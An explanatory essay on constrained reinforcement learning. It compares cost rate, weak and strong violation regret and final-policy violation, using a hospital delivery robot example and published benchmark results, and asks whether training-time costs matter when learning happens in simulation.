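# Safety during training or safety of the final policy: what to measure when reinforcement learning happens in simulation

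## Constrained reinforcement learning and two ways to measure its safety

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program, called the agent, observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that is high when the action has helped with the task. Its policy is the rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every state. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to the end. The aim of training is to find a policy with the highest possible average total reward per episode.

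Learning by trial and error is a problem when errors can hurt people or break things. Safe reinforcement learning addresses this problem, and its researchers judge their methods in two ways. They can add up the harm the agent does while it learns, or check after training whether the policy that goes into use stays within a safety limit. Both matter when the agent learns on a real hospital floor. In a simulator, a program that stands in for the real setting, a crash breaks nothing, so many researchers conclude that only the final policy's safety matters. Whether they are right depends on what each measure counts.

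### A reward to maximise and a cost to limit

A robot might deliver medicines in a hospital, with each episode being one delivery round of 100 steps. The robot earns reward for its deliveries and incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends in a hazard zone, such as the strip of corridor in front of the emergency lifts. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) used the same kind of cost for Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks, where a step costs 1 if it involves an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise.

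Write J_r(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π over an episode, and J_c(π) for its expected total cost. With a cost limit d, the problem is:

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

A decision problem of this form is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A policy counts as safe if its expected cost per episode is at most d.

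Suppose the hospital sets d = 4, and the robot has two routes. The shortcut runs through the hazard zone and brings a reward of 10 at a cost of 8. The detour avoids the zone and brings a reward of 6 at no cost. Always taking the shortcut breaks the limit, while always taking the detour leaves the allowance unused. The best safe policy chooses each route with probability 1/2 at the start of each round, which gives an expected reward of 8 and an expected cost of exactly 4. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, stress that the optimal policy of a CMDP may have to be random, whereas an ordinary decision problem of the kind they study always has an optimal policy without randomness.

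A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty w from the reward for each hazard step. In the example, this makes the shortcut worth 10 − 8w and the detour worth 6. The robot always takes the shortcut when w is below 0.5 and always takes the detour when w is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the two routes are worth the same, so no fixed penalty makes the coin toss better than both of them. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) state more generally, in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, that maximising reward with a fixed penalty is generally not equivalent to solving the constrained problem. Ray and colleagues add that a designer cannot check, before running the algorithm, which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe agent, and one that is too large can produce an agent that learns nothing.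 A cost limit lets the designer specify the safety requirement directly.

### Why training produces many policies

The robot starts without a map of rewards and costs, so it has to try a policy, record what happens, adjust the policy a little and try again. The policy is usually a neural network, and each adjustment changes the network's parameters. Training therefore produces a sequence of policies π_1, π_2, …, π_K, one for each of K episodes in the simplest case. The early ones are often close to random. At the end, the engineers freeze the last policy or an earlier checkpoint and put this final policy into use.

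The limit can apply to every policy produced during training or only to the final one. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) define both versions in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. In the ordinary CMDP, J_c(π) ≤ d must hold for the solution. In the stricter version, which they describe as the ideal, it must hold for every policy up to the current one. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, similarly divide methods into those designed to ensure safety after convergence (once the policy has settled) and those designed to ensure it during training as well. The drawback of the second group is that some methods need much prior knowledge about the environment, others need a safe policy to start from, and both kinds explore more cautiously.

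The commonest approach, the Lagrangian method, belongs to the first group. It keeps a penalty but lets the size of the penalty change during training. In symbols, the method looks for

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the penalty weight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint. Training alternates between two steps. First the algorithm improves the policy for reward minus λ times cost. Then it adjusts the price:

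new λ = max(0, λ + η · (J_c(π_k) − d))

with a small step size η. While the policy's cost is above the limit the bracket is positive and λ rises; while the cost is below the limit λ falls, though never under zero.

Suppose the hospital robot starts with λ = 0, η is 0.05, and the robot always switches completely to whichever route scores better. The first policy takes the shortcut. Its cost of 8 is 4 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.2. After two more rounds λ is 0.6, past the break-even point of 0.5, and the robot switches to the detour. The cost is then 4 under the limit, so λ drops to 0.4 and the robot returns to the shortcut. Real policies change more gradually, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes oscillation as a widely recognised problem with methods that use a single multiplier.

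The settings of λ also affect how much cost the agent accumulates during training. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a later benchmark suite, a higher starting value makes early exploration safer but can limit task performance, while a lower one delays the agent's search for safe policies. So two engineers using the same algorithm and the same limit can get quite different amounts of violation during training.

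### Four measures

The simplest record of a training run is its cost rate, which Ray and colleagues define as

cost rate = (sum of all costs in training) / (number of environment steps in training)

The cost rate includes every unit of cost, even from policies that were well inside the limit. It uses the costs that actually occurred, whereas the next two measures use expected costs.

Those two come from learning theory, which uses the word "regret" for a shortfall that accumulates over training. Efroni and colleagues define one regret for the main objective and another for the constraint, and they give each in two versions. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call the versions weak and strong. For a single cost limit the two violation regrets are

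weak violation regret = Σ (J_c(π_k) − d), summed over k = 1, …, K

strong violation regret = Σ max(0, J_c(π_k) − d), summed over k = 1, …, K

With several limits, one computes the sum for each and takes the largest. The strong version differs from the weak one only in the max(0, ·), which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the weak version, a very cautious episode contributes a negative number that offsets an earlier violation, which Efroni and colleagues call error cancellation. Strong regret is never smaller than weak regret, so an upper bound on strong regret is also an upper bound on weak regret, but the reverse does not hold. Müller and colleagues object to the cancellation because a vehicle that crashes into a wall does not undo the crash by driving over-carefully in the next episode.

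All three of these figures are forms of cost regret, a convenient umbrella name for any total or average of costs or violations over the whole of training. The fourth measure ignores the path and looks at one policy only. If π_F is the final policy, then

violation of the final policy = max(0, J_c(π_F) − d)

Ray and colleagues also use this quantity, but they divide it by the violation of an agent trained without any limit. A score of 1 therefore means that the agent is no safer than that unconstrained agent.

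Comparing two robots shows how far the four can diverge. The hospital robot trains for 1,000 episodes as just described, taking the shortcut three times and then alternating between detour and shortcut, starting and ending with the detour. A second robot takes 20 hazard steps in each of its first 100 episodes and follows the coin-toss policy after that.

| Measure | Alternating robot | Robot with a bad start |
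|---|---|---|
| Cost rate | 0.040 | 0.056 |
| Weak violation regret | 8 | 1,600 |
| Strong violation regret | 2,004 | 1,600 |
| Violation of the final policy | 0 | 0 |

The second robot did worse by cost rate and weak regret, but not by strong regret. The first robot broke the limit in 501 of its episodes, and the detours in between don't offset those violations under strong regret. Both robots end with a safe policy, but the alternating robot's zero in the first column is partly luck. If training had stopped one episode sooner, its last policy would have been the shortcut, with a violation of 4.

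The first two rows agree because, when all episodes have the same length T, weak violation regret equals K · (T × cost rate − d), apart from the chance difference between actual and expected costs. The two figures then give the same information, but the cost rate is measured from zero and the regret from the limit d. Ray and colleagues in effect use this relation when they note that the average training episode kept to the limit if T × cost rate is at most d. They also concede that a run whose costs swing widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

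The different zero points still matter. A robot that spends exactly 4 steps in the hazard zone in every round has a cost rate of 0.04 and no violation regret of either kind. The cost rate suits readers who regard every hazard step as a danger to a patient, while violation regret suits those who accept the risk of 4 steps per round and count only the excess as a failure.

### What a safety limit can require

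So far the limit has applied to expected cost, as it does in most well-known algorithms. This limit is permissive. The coin-toss policy meets it exactly, even though the robot spends 8 steps in the hazard zone in half of its rounds. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven common formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Two alternatives to expected cost matter most here.

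A per-step limit requires the cost of each step to stay below a threshold. Zhao and colleagues argue that many critical real-world constraints are of this type. A car must avoid collisions at every step, whatever its average cost over the journey, and a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. A joint chance constraint is less absolute, since it limits the probability of entering an unsafe state at least once in an episode to at most some δ.

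A policy can meet one of these limits and fail another. Suppose the robot cuts the corner of the hazard zone for one step in every round. Its expected cost is 1, below the limit of 4, but its probability of at least one unsafe step is 100 per cent. If it instead avoids the zone in 95 rounds out of 100 and gets stuck there for 90 steps in each of the other five, it meets a 10 per cent limit on the probability of failure, but its expected cost of 4.5 is too high. A policy can also meet a per-step limit and still accumulate a high total cost. If costs were graded, with 0.1 for each step taken slightly too fast, a robot could stay within a per-step limit of 0.2 throughout and still reach a total of 10.

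There is one dependable link. The probability that something happens at least once is never greater than the expected number of times it happens, so

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ expected number of unsafe steps

and an engineer who wants the probability of failure below δ can set the limit on expected hazard steps to δ. For the robot and a 10 per cent risk that means d = 0.1 in place of 4. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the same idea into the cost function. With T + 1 time steps in an episode, an unsafe state costs 1 − δ/(T + 1) and a safe one −δ/(T + 1). The total is then the number of unsafe steps minus δ, and holding its expectation at or below zero guarantees the limit on probability. (The guarantee is exact without discounting, that is, when late steps weigh as much as early ones. Otherwise a small error remains.)

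A low risk of failure does not guarantee a low expected number of unsafe steps. The robot that rarely gets stuck has only a 5 per cent risk of failure but would fail the d = 0.1 test by a wide margin, so the conversion rules out some policies that the hospital might accept. The conversion also works only if the limit on expected unsafe steps is as small as δ. Limiting the average share of time in unsafe states to δ is a much weaker condition. The corner-cutting robot spends 1 per cent of its time in the hazard zone but enters it every round. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) treats this weaker condition as necessary for safety but not sufficient.

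Both measures depend on the kind of limit. With a per-step limit, for instance, it is natural to count the steps that broke the limit during training and to check whether the final policy ever breaks it. A report of zero violation therefore means little unless the reader knows which limit it refers to.

### The same measures in a simulator

Suppose the robot does all its learning in a simulated hospital, where entering the hazard zone harms nobody. The cost rate and both violation regrets are sums over training episodes, so they measure only what happens in the simulation. The violation of the final policy depends on J_c, which is an expected cost in a particular environment. If an engineer computes it from simulated test rounds, it too describes only the simulated hospital. The final policy will run in a real hospital, and patients care about its expected cost there.

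For some researchers, how an agent is trained already determines whether safety during training is a concern. Wachi and colleagues count methods that learn from a fixed dataset as inherently safe during training, because the agent never interacts with the environment while it learns. Müller and colleagues call a bound on strong regret crucial for the many applications in which no simulator is available and the agent has to learn in the real environment. If every training episode takes place in a simulator, which of these quantities measures harm to anyone?

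## The case for counting cost during training, and the reply from simulation

Ray and colleagues accept that costs in a simulator harm nobody, and they write that unsafe exploration is "usually not concerning" when all training happens there. They still recommend reporting the cost rate because they predict that agents will increasingly learn in the real world.

### The argument from real-world training

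Most of the successes of reinforcement learning up to 2019 came from simulators, where an agent's mistakes had no meaningful consequences. Ray and colleagues argue that for many other problems, engineers will have no simulator, or only one too crude to teach behaviour that works in reality. They grant that techniques for transferring a policy from simulation to reality may help. Still, they expect training to move into the real world for problems centred on interaction between people and AI and for those involving very complex systems. A robot that makes a mistake while exploring in the real world can injure someone, and a power-grid controller can damage critical infrastructure. They conclude that researchers should treat safe exploration as a critical problem and measure progress on it.

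The argument depends mostly on the prediction. The hospital's engineers could probably simulate corridors and lifts quite well, but they would find it much harder to simulate nurses and visitors, who may step aside for a robot, freeze in front of it or try to squeeze past. If the robot has to learn about people from real people, its hazard steps during that phase endanger real patients. If a simulator is good enough, the argument gives the hospital no reason to care how often the robot blocked the simulated lifts while learning.

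The argument also concerns algorithms more than any particular robot. Safety Gym is itself a simulator, so the cost rates measured in it don't measure real harm. They serve as forecasts, because an algorithm that meets few hazards while learning in Safety Gym may also meet few while learning in a real building. OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), says that if deep reinforcement learning is applied to the real world, algorithms will need to be safe even while learning, like a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. It remains unclear how accurate the forecasts are, because Ray and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation and describe their environments as inspired by real robotics problems, not exact simulations of them.

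### Why they chose the cost rate

Before Safety Gym, researchers had no agreed way to compare the safety of training runs. According to Ray and colleagues, some looked at curves of expected cost and preferred methods with fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. Others counted how often the agent entered an undesired state throughout training. Ray and colleagues prefer the second approach and add that the count should cover everything the agent did. Costs from separate test episodes are not enough, since an agent can behave well in tests and badly while exploring.

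They recommend reporting three figures for each run: the return of the final policy (its average total reward per episode), its expected cost, and the cost rate. They call the choice of cost rate "potentially controversial" but argue that a lower rate means fewer unsafe things happened, that a rate is easier to interpret than a total, and that it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. They also want costs below the limit to count, because equal sums of costs usually represent equal amounts of risk. They see no good reason to ignore the first four hazard steps in a delivery round and count the fifth.

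I think two of these grounds are in tension, or at least they would be

 if researchers compared runs of very different lengths. A run ten times as long at the same cost rate contains ten times as many unsafe steps, so equal rates do not mean equal risk. Ray and colleagues admit a related flaw, which is that a much longer run can average away a bad start. The robot with a bad start from the earlier comparison had a cost rate of 0.056 after 1,000 episodes. If it carried on with the coin-toss policy until episode 10,000, its rate would fall to about 0.042, close to the 0.040 of a robot that had kept to the limit throughout. The early violations would be exactly as numerous as before.

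The cost rate also doesn't show how the unsafe steps are spread out. Suppose two robots train for equally long. One enters the hazard zone 100 times for a single step each, while the other enters once and stays for 100 steps. Their cost rates are the same, but in a real corridor the first would be a brief nuisance on 100 occasions and the second would block the emergency lifts for a whole round. The longest run of consecutive unsafe steps distinguishes them, since it is 1 for the first robot and 100 for the second. This measure is an improvement for anyone who trains on a hospital floor, but it doesn't answer the objection from simulation, because a long blockage of simulated lifts is as harmless as a short one. Engineers can, however, also compute it for the final policy, where a long run of unsafe steps is a warning about deployment.

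### What the 2019 experiment found

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms on 18 environments, which combine three simulated robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. The robots are the simple Point, the wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo. Each must reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target, while avoiding things such as hazardous areas, fragile vases and moving obstacles. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one arrangement.

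Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25, so a run that averages exactly the limit has a cost rate of 25/1,000 = 0.025. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. Even at the target rate, 10 million steps include 250,000 unsafe ones. No hospital would accept that from a real robot, so the experiment can only be preparation for real-world learning with far fewer mistakes.

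Two of the algorithms, PPO and TRPO, are standard methods that do not account for cost. Two more add the Lagrangian penalty to them. The fifth, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), calculates a new penalty at every update and is designed to enforce the limit throughout training. The results below are averages over all 18 environments, with three independent runs (random seeds) in each. Ray and colleagues scaled every figure so that PPO scores 1.

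| Algorithm | Return | Violation at the end of training | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit but gave up most of the return. CPO kept much more of the return but exceeded the limit by a wide margin. CPO was designed for safety during training, yet its cost rate was more than twice that of either Lagrangian method, which suggests that an algorithm's purpose is a poor guide to how much cost it will incur. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to satisfy the constraints to approximation errors.

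Of the two Lagrangian methods, PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate and TRPO-Lagrangian the lower final violation, but the separate results for each robot do not support the conclusion that the two measures favor different methods. For Point and Car, the cost rates differ by at most 0.006, and each method has the lower rate on one of the two robots. Nearly the whole gap in cost rate comes from Doggo, where the rate is 0.218 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.277 for TRPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.0 on that robot, so its lower cost rate came with a failure to learn the task.

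The ranking on final violation is no more certain. TRPO-Lagrangian does better than PPO-Lagrangian on Point (0.014 against 0.054) and worse on Car (0.022 against 0.004). The published averages include no measure of spread, and Ray and colleagues caution that their hand-tuned settings do not show the best each type of algorithm can do. Three seeds per environment are too few to rank the two Lagrangian methods on either safety measure, though they are enough to separate CPO from both, since CPO's final violation is more than 20 times theirs on average and much higher on every robot.

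Apart from that one reversal, the two measures rank the five algorithms in the same order. Some agreement is expected, because the cost rate partly measures the final policy too. Once a long run has settled, each further episode contributes roughly the final policy's cost to the average.

Another limitation of the scaled cost rate is that it compares an algorithm with PPO rather than with the limit. If PPO has 100 unsafe steps per episode in some environment, a score of 0.245 means 24.5 steps, just inside the limit of 25, but if PPO has 200, the same score means 49. To tell whether the average training episode was safe, a reader needs the unscaled figure.

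### How the ranking rule treats training costs

Ray and colleagues put the safety of the final policy ahead of the cost rate. When comparing training runs, they rank every agent that breaks the limit at the end of training below every agent that keeps it. The cost rate matters only among the agents that keep the limit. If two of these have trained for equally long, one dominates the other when it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the remaining measure. To compare whole algorithms, they apply a similar rule to the averages and allow for noise in the violation.

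CPO therefore ranks below the Lagrangian methods regardless of its cost rate. Neither Lagrangian method dominates the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate.

The hospital robot example shows how the rule can go wrong when training happens in simulation. Suppose three algorithms train for the same length of time in the simulated hospital, with a limit of 4, and their final policies differ only in how often they take the shortcut.

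| Algorithm | Final policy takes the shortcut | Return | Expected cost | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1/2 of rounds | 8 | 4 | 0.08 |
| Cautious | 1/4 of rounds | 7 | 2 | 0.03 |
| Drifting | 3/4 of rounds | 9 | 6 | 0.02 |

The drifting algorithm took the detour for most of training and moved towards the shortcut near the end. It has the lowest cost rate, but the rule still ranks it last because a low cost rate cannot make up for an unsafe final policy. That ranking is correct for a hospital that will receive only the final policy.

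The comparison between bold and cautious is more troublesome. Bold produces the best policy that the limit allows, and by the hospital's own standard that policy is safe. Yet the rule declares no winner, because cautious caused less cost on the way. If both had ended with the same policy, the rule would even put cautious ahead, although the hospital would receive an identical robot from either. (A hospital might still prefer cautious because its final policy spends fewer steps in the hazard zone. That would be a reason to lower the limit, and has nothing to do with the cost rate.)

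### The reply from simulation

The objection to counting simulated costs is that, if violations during training harm nobody, a benchmark that penalises them can favour an algorithm that gives its users a worse policy, or no better one. Such a benchmark may also steer research towards methods that restrict exploration, which has drawbacks.

Zhao and colleagues describe this tradeoff in their survey. Methods that aim for safety only after convergence scale more easily than those that stay safe throughout training, and they can visit unsafe states while exploring, which helps them earn more reward. But they usually lack a theoretical guarantee of safety. Zhao and colleagues consider safety after convergence weaker than safety throughout training, but still "highly valuable" where engineers can contain the risks of unsafe states before convergence.

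A simulator contains those risks about as well as anything could. A fenced test hall with foam obstacles would also contain some of them, so the condition is somewhat broader than simulation. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that safety after convergence suits agents that are unlikely to do harm early on but become more dangerous as they grow proficient. This case is less convincing because an untrained agent may well have more accidents than a trained one, and that seems the more likely pattern for a robot whose early policies are nearly random.

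*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a survey, also makes this distinction, treating training and deployment as connected stages with separate weaknesses. Its example is an autonomous car, which should explore without crashing during training and keep to its safety constraints during deployment. The car should also cope with cities, weather and seasons other than those it trained in. If training takes place in a simulator, the original reason for requiring the car not to crash while learning no longer applies. The other two requirements remain, and the last becomes harder to meet because the simulator can add another difference between training and deployment.

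A team that has a simulator can still do some of its training on the real system, so it may still need to measure safety during training. The simulator can help make that training safer. Zhao and colleagues describe a method in which an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action and a separate safety layer tests it for one step in a simulator, such as a digital twin (a simulated copy of the real system). If the action is unsafe, the layer replaces it with a nearby safe one. A hospital could use its simulator this way to protect a robot that learns on the real floor, though the protection is only as good as the simulator's prediction of the next step.

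The reply is convincing for the decision it addresses. A hospital that trains its robot entirely in simulation gains nothing by deducting points for simulated accidents when it chooses which final policy to install. Ray and colleagues could accept this and still defend their benchmark, because they want to know which algorithms people could one day train in a real building. Someone choosing an algorithm for that purpose needs to estimate how much harm it would do during training, and it is safer to do this in a simulator than around patients.

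### Has training moved to the real world?

The disagreement then depends on how common real-world training is. Ray and colleagues made their prediction in November 2019 and didn't say when the shift should happen. In a 2022 survey, Xu and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning had started to shift towards deployment on real-world problems. In a survey a year later, Zhao and colleagues contrasted its success in simulation with the many challenges that real applications still posed.

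Neither remark confirms the prediction, which was about where agents learn. A delivery robot that learned everything in simulation and then worked in a hospital would be an example of real-world deployment, but also a small piece of evidence against the claim that training has to move to the real world. The use of simulated benchmarks doesn't refute the prediction either, because researchers would use simulators to compare dangerous learning algorithms even if many of those algorithms were meant for real robots.

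The general trend hardly matters for a particular project. The hospital's engineers know where their robot trains and can choose their measure accordingly, but they need to watch for a change of setting partway through. If the robot learns in simulation for a year and then spends a week adjusting its policy on the real floor, the costs of that week are real, and an average over the whole year would hide them. The cost rate should then cover only the real week.

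### Exploration that continues after training

An exchange on the online forum LessWrong about what safe exploration means complicates the debate by distinguishing exploration across episodes from exploration within an episode. The training algorithm explores across episodes when it tries out different policies to find a better one. A policy explores within an episode when it gathers information it needs for its task, as a hospital robot does when it edges round a corner to see whether a trolley blocks the corridor.

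Safety Gym's cost rate adds up costs over all of training, so it includes both kinds of exploration. When a robot is trained in simulation, exploration across episodes ends once the engineers freeze the final policy, and its costs stay in the simulator. Exploration within an episode, such as edging round corners, continues after deployment. If that is dangerous, it adds to the final policy's expected cost and will put real patients at risk. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss every simulated cost of exploration as a by-product of learning.

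Alex Ray, first author of the Safety Gym paper, questioned how long the separation will last. In a reply to Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher now at the AI company Anthropic, Ray tentatively predicted that the boundaries between episodes would probably become obsolete, partly because humans learn without them. The two kinds of exploration would then merge, and Ray was happy to call the result safe exploration.

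If agents kept learning after deployment, the reply from simulation would be considerably weaker. Such an agent has no frozen final policy to check. Any harm from its exploration falls on the people around it for as long as it operates, so a running cost rate becomes a measure of harm in use. The reply depends on training having a clear end, and training in simulation does not guarantee one.

### What benchmark tables report now

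At least one set of results already emphasizes the final policy. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the results page of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, lists reward and cost for 20 algorithms on 14 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. The figures describe performance after 10 million training steps with a cost limit of 25, and the accompanying script runs five seeds. The table has no column for the cost rate, so readers who care about costs during training have to work out the comparison themselves from training curves and logs.

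The test is still hard without the cost rate. CPO's average cost is within the limit on all six tasks that involve moving a simulated body, such as an ant or a humanoid. The other eight are navigation tasks like those in Safety Gym, in which Point and Car robots must reach goals or press buttons. CPO exceeds the limit on all eight, in line with what Ray and colleagues found. TRPO-Lagrangian is within the limit on two of them, over by less than 2 on three, and over by between 6 and 15 on the other three.

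The results also vary a good deal between runs. On the easier Point navigation task, PPO-Lagrangian has an average cost of 25.80, barely over the limit, but a spread of 34.99. TRPO-Lagrangian has an average of 22.98 and a spread of 8.45. A hospital would install the policy from a single run, so with PPO-Lagrangian it could easily end up with a much worse robot than the average suggests.

Some entries may look safer than they are. On the harder button task for the Car robot, a version of TRPO with early termination earns a reward of 5.07 at a cost of 25.00, with a spread of 0.00. No other type of constrained method earns more than 1.49 there, so a ranking by final return and cost would put early termination first. But early termination ends an episode once its cost reaches the limit. A cost of exactly 25.00 with no variation suggests that every episode was cut off at the limit, and that the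 policy had not learned to stay below it by itself.

In a simulator, the episode ends after the last permitted hazard step. A hospital robot that switched itself off then would still be standing in front of the emergency lifts.

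## What a regret bound says about the final policy

A hospital that trains its robot in simulation might still want to know a run's cost regret if low regret reliably meant a safe final policy. Theorists have proved many upper bounds on violation regret, and some of them also apply to the final policy, but the most common kind applies only to a final policy that few engineers would install.

### A better record and a worse ending

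Suppose two algorithms each train for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost limit of 25. Run A alternates between a policy with an expected cost of 0 and one with an expected cost of 50. Run B spends its first 100 episodes on policies that cost 200 and the other 900 on policies that cost 20.

| Measure | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost rate | 0.025 | 0.038 |
| Weak violation regret | 0 | 13,000 |
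| Strong violation regret | 12,500 | 17,500 |
| Violation of the last policy | 0 or 25 | 0 |

In run A, 500 episodes are 25 over the limit and 500 are 25 under it, so the weak regret is zero and the strong regret is 500 × 25 = 12,500. In run B, the first 100 episodes are 175 over the limit and the next 900 are 5 under it, so the weak regret is (100 × 175) − (900 × 5) = 17,500 − 4,500 = 13,000.

Run A looks better on all three measures of training, but only run B is sure to end with a safe policy. Run A's final policy is safe or unsafe depending on whether the engineers stop after an odd or an even number of episodes.

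Error cancellation explains A's perfect weak regret but not why its strong regret is also lower than B's, since strong regret doesn't allow cancellation. The more basic problem is that a total doesn't depend on the order of the episodes. If run B's 100 bad episodes had come at the end, all three training figures would be the same, but its last policy would have a cost of 200.

The engineers could go back to one of A's cost-free checkpoints, which would be safe but might perform poorly. If A alternates between a detour and a shortcut, as the hospital robot did, the best safe policy is a random mix of the two routes, and no checkpoint contains that mix. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) notes that, in general, nobody can directly extract an optimal safe policy from methods that oscillate.

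### Why Lagrangian training swings back and forth

Run A exaggerates something that the Lagrangian method really does. Theorists call the method "primal-dual" because it adjusts the policy (the primal variable) and the price λ (the dual variable) side by side. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller and colleagues write the standard version as a pair of updates. Stated for costs, they are

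π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) · exp(η · Q_k(s, a))

λ_{k+1} = λ_k + η · (J_c(π_k) − d), kept between 0 and a ceiling λ_max

Here Q_k(s, a) is the expected total of reward minus λ_k times cost over the rest of the episode if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π_k. The first line multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows with Q_k(s, a), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The second line is the earlier update for λ, with an upper limit added.

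The hospital robot also swings between its routes when it changes gradually instead of switching completely each time. Let p be its probability of taking the shortcut, which brings 4 more reward and 8 more cost than the detour. The shortcut's advantage is 4 − 8λ, so p rises whenever λ is below 0.5. The expected cost is 8p and the limit is 4, so λ rises whenever p is above 1/2. The solution is p = 1/2 with λ = 0.5.

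Suppose p has been low and has just climbed to 1/2. The policy is now optimal, but λ fell the whole time the robot was under the limit. It is now well below 0.5, so the updates still favor the shortcut and p keeps rising. By the time λ has climbed back to 0.5, p is far above 1/2 and the robot is over the limit, so λ keeps rising too. Each variable passes its correct value when the other is furthest from its own. Smaller steps slow this oscillation but don't stop it.

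Adding up the price updates shows why such a run can nevertheless have a low weak regret. As long as the price stays below its ceiling, each update raises it by at least η · (J_c(π_k) − d), so over K episodes

weak violation regret ≤ (λ_{K+1} − λ_1) / η ≤ λ_max / η

apart from estimation errors when the algorithm has to learn the costs as it goes. With a step size proportional to 1/√K, the right-hand side grows like √K, which is slower than the number of episodes. Such growth is called sublinear, and it means that the average per episode shrinks towards zero. But all the inequality uses is that the price has stayed within its range. In run A the price goes up by 25η, comes down by 25η, and could continue like that forever. Müller and colleagues accordingly blame the cancellation on the optimisation method and do not expect a cleverer proof to remove it.

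### Turning regret into a policy

A weak-regret bound does say something exact about one policy, the mixture policy. To run it, the engineers store every policy from training and draw one at random, each with probability 1/K. Its expected cost is the average of all the expected costs, so

J_c(mixture) − d = (weak violation regret) / K

Run A's mixture policy has a cost of exactly 25, which meets the limit. Run B's has a cost of 38, which exceeds the limit by 13, although B has been producing safe policies for 900 episodes. Under the usual conversion from regret to policy, A therefore passes despite its unreliable ending and B fails despite its reliable one, because B's early mistakes stay in the mixture.

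*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard theorem guarantees only an average over the random draw of a policy from the mixture. On average, the reward is within some ε of the best safe reward and the limit is broken by at most ε, but a single policy from the mixture may violate the limit badly.

It therefore matters how often the engineers draw a policy. If they deploy run A's mixture for 1,000 episodes and draw afresh before each, about half of the episodes will cost 50, and the average cost will probably be within a point or two of 25. If they draw once and install the result, the average will be either 0 or 50 for as long as the robot is in service. Both procedures have an expected cost of 25 before the first draw, but the second gives a hospital an even chance of getting a robot that permanently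 breaks the limit.

Strong regret measures the risk of drawing once. The expected violation of a policy drawn a single time and kept is

(strong violation regret) / K

which is 12.5 for run A and 17.5 for run B. Run B's figure combines a 90 per cent chance of a safe policy with a 10 per cent chance of a terrible one. Fresh draws would do B no good, since its mixture is over the limit anyway. They help only when the average over all policies is acceptable.

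Lu and colleagues note that fresh draws also require engineers to store every intermediate policy, which for a neural network means thousands of copies. They write that, in practice, people run the primal-dual method and deploy the last policy, giving up the guarantee for convenience. That policy tends to be sensitive to the algorithm's settings and may oscillate.

In a small problem with a known model, a single random policy can replace the mixture. Write μ(s, a) for how often the mixture visits state s and takes action a there. The policy

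π(a|s) = μ(s, a) / (sum of μ(s, a′) over all actions a′)

has the same expected reward and cost. The weighting by visits is essential. Suppose one policy turns left at two successive junctions, another turns right at both, and any change of direction leads into the hazard zone. Neither policy ever enters it, and neither does their mixture. A policy that simply averaged their action probabilities at each junction would enter it half the time. The weighted version avoids this, because after a left turn it counts only the policy that actually goes there. But it needs visit frequencies for every state, and a robot with cameras has far too many states to list.

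### How many episodes can be unsafe

A bound on strong regret limits the number of bad policies directly. Let N_ε be the number of episodes in which the policy exceeds the limit by at least ε. Each of them adds at least ε to the strong regret R, and no other episode subtracts anything, so ε · N_ε ≤ R, or

N_ε ≤ R / ε

This is Markov's inequality applied to a randomly chosen episode. For run A and ε = 25, it gives an upper bound of 500 unsafe episodes, which is the true number. For run B and ε = 50, the bound is 350, while the true number is 100. The bound can be uninformative when ε is small. For run A and ε = 5, it is 2,500, which is more than the 1,000 episodes in the run.

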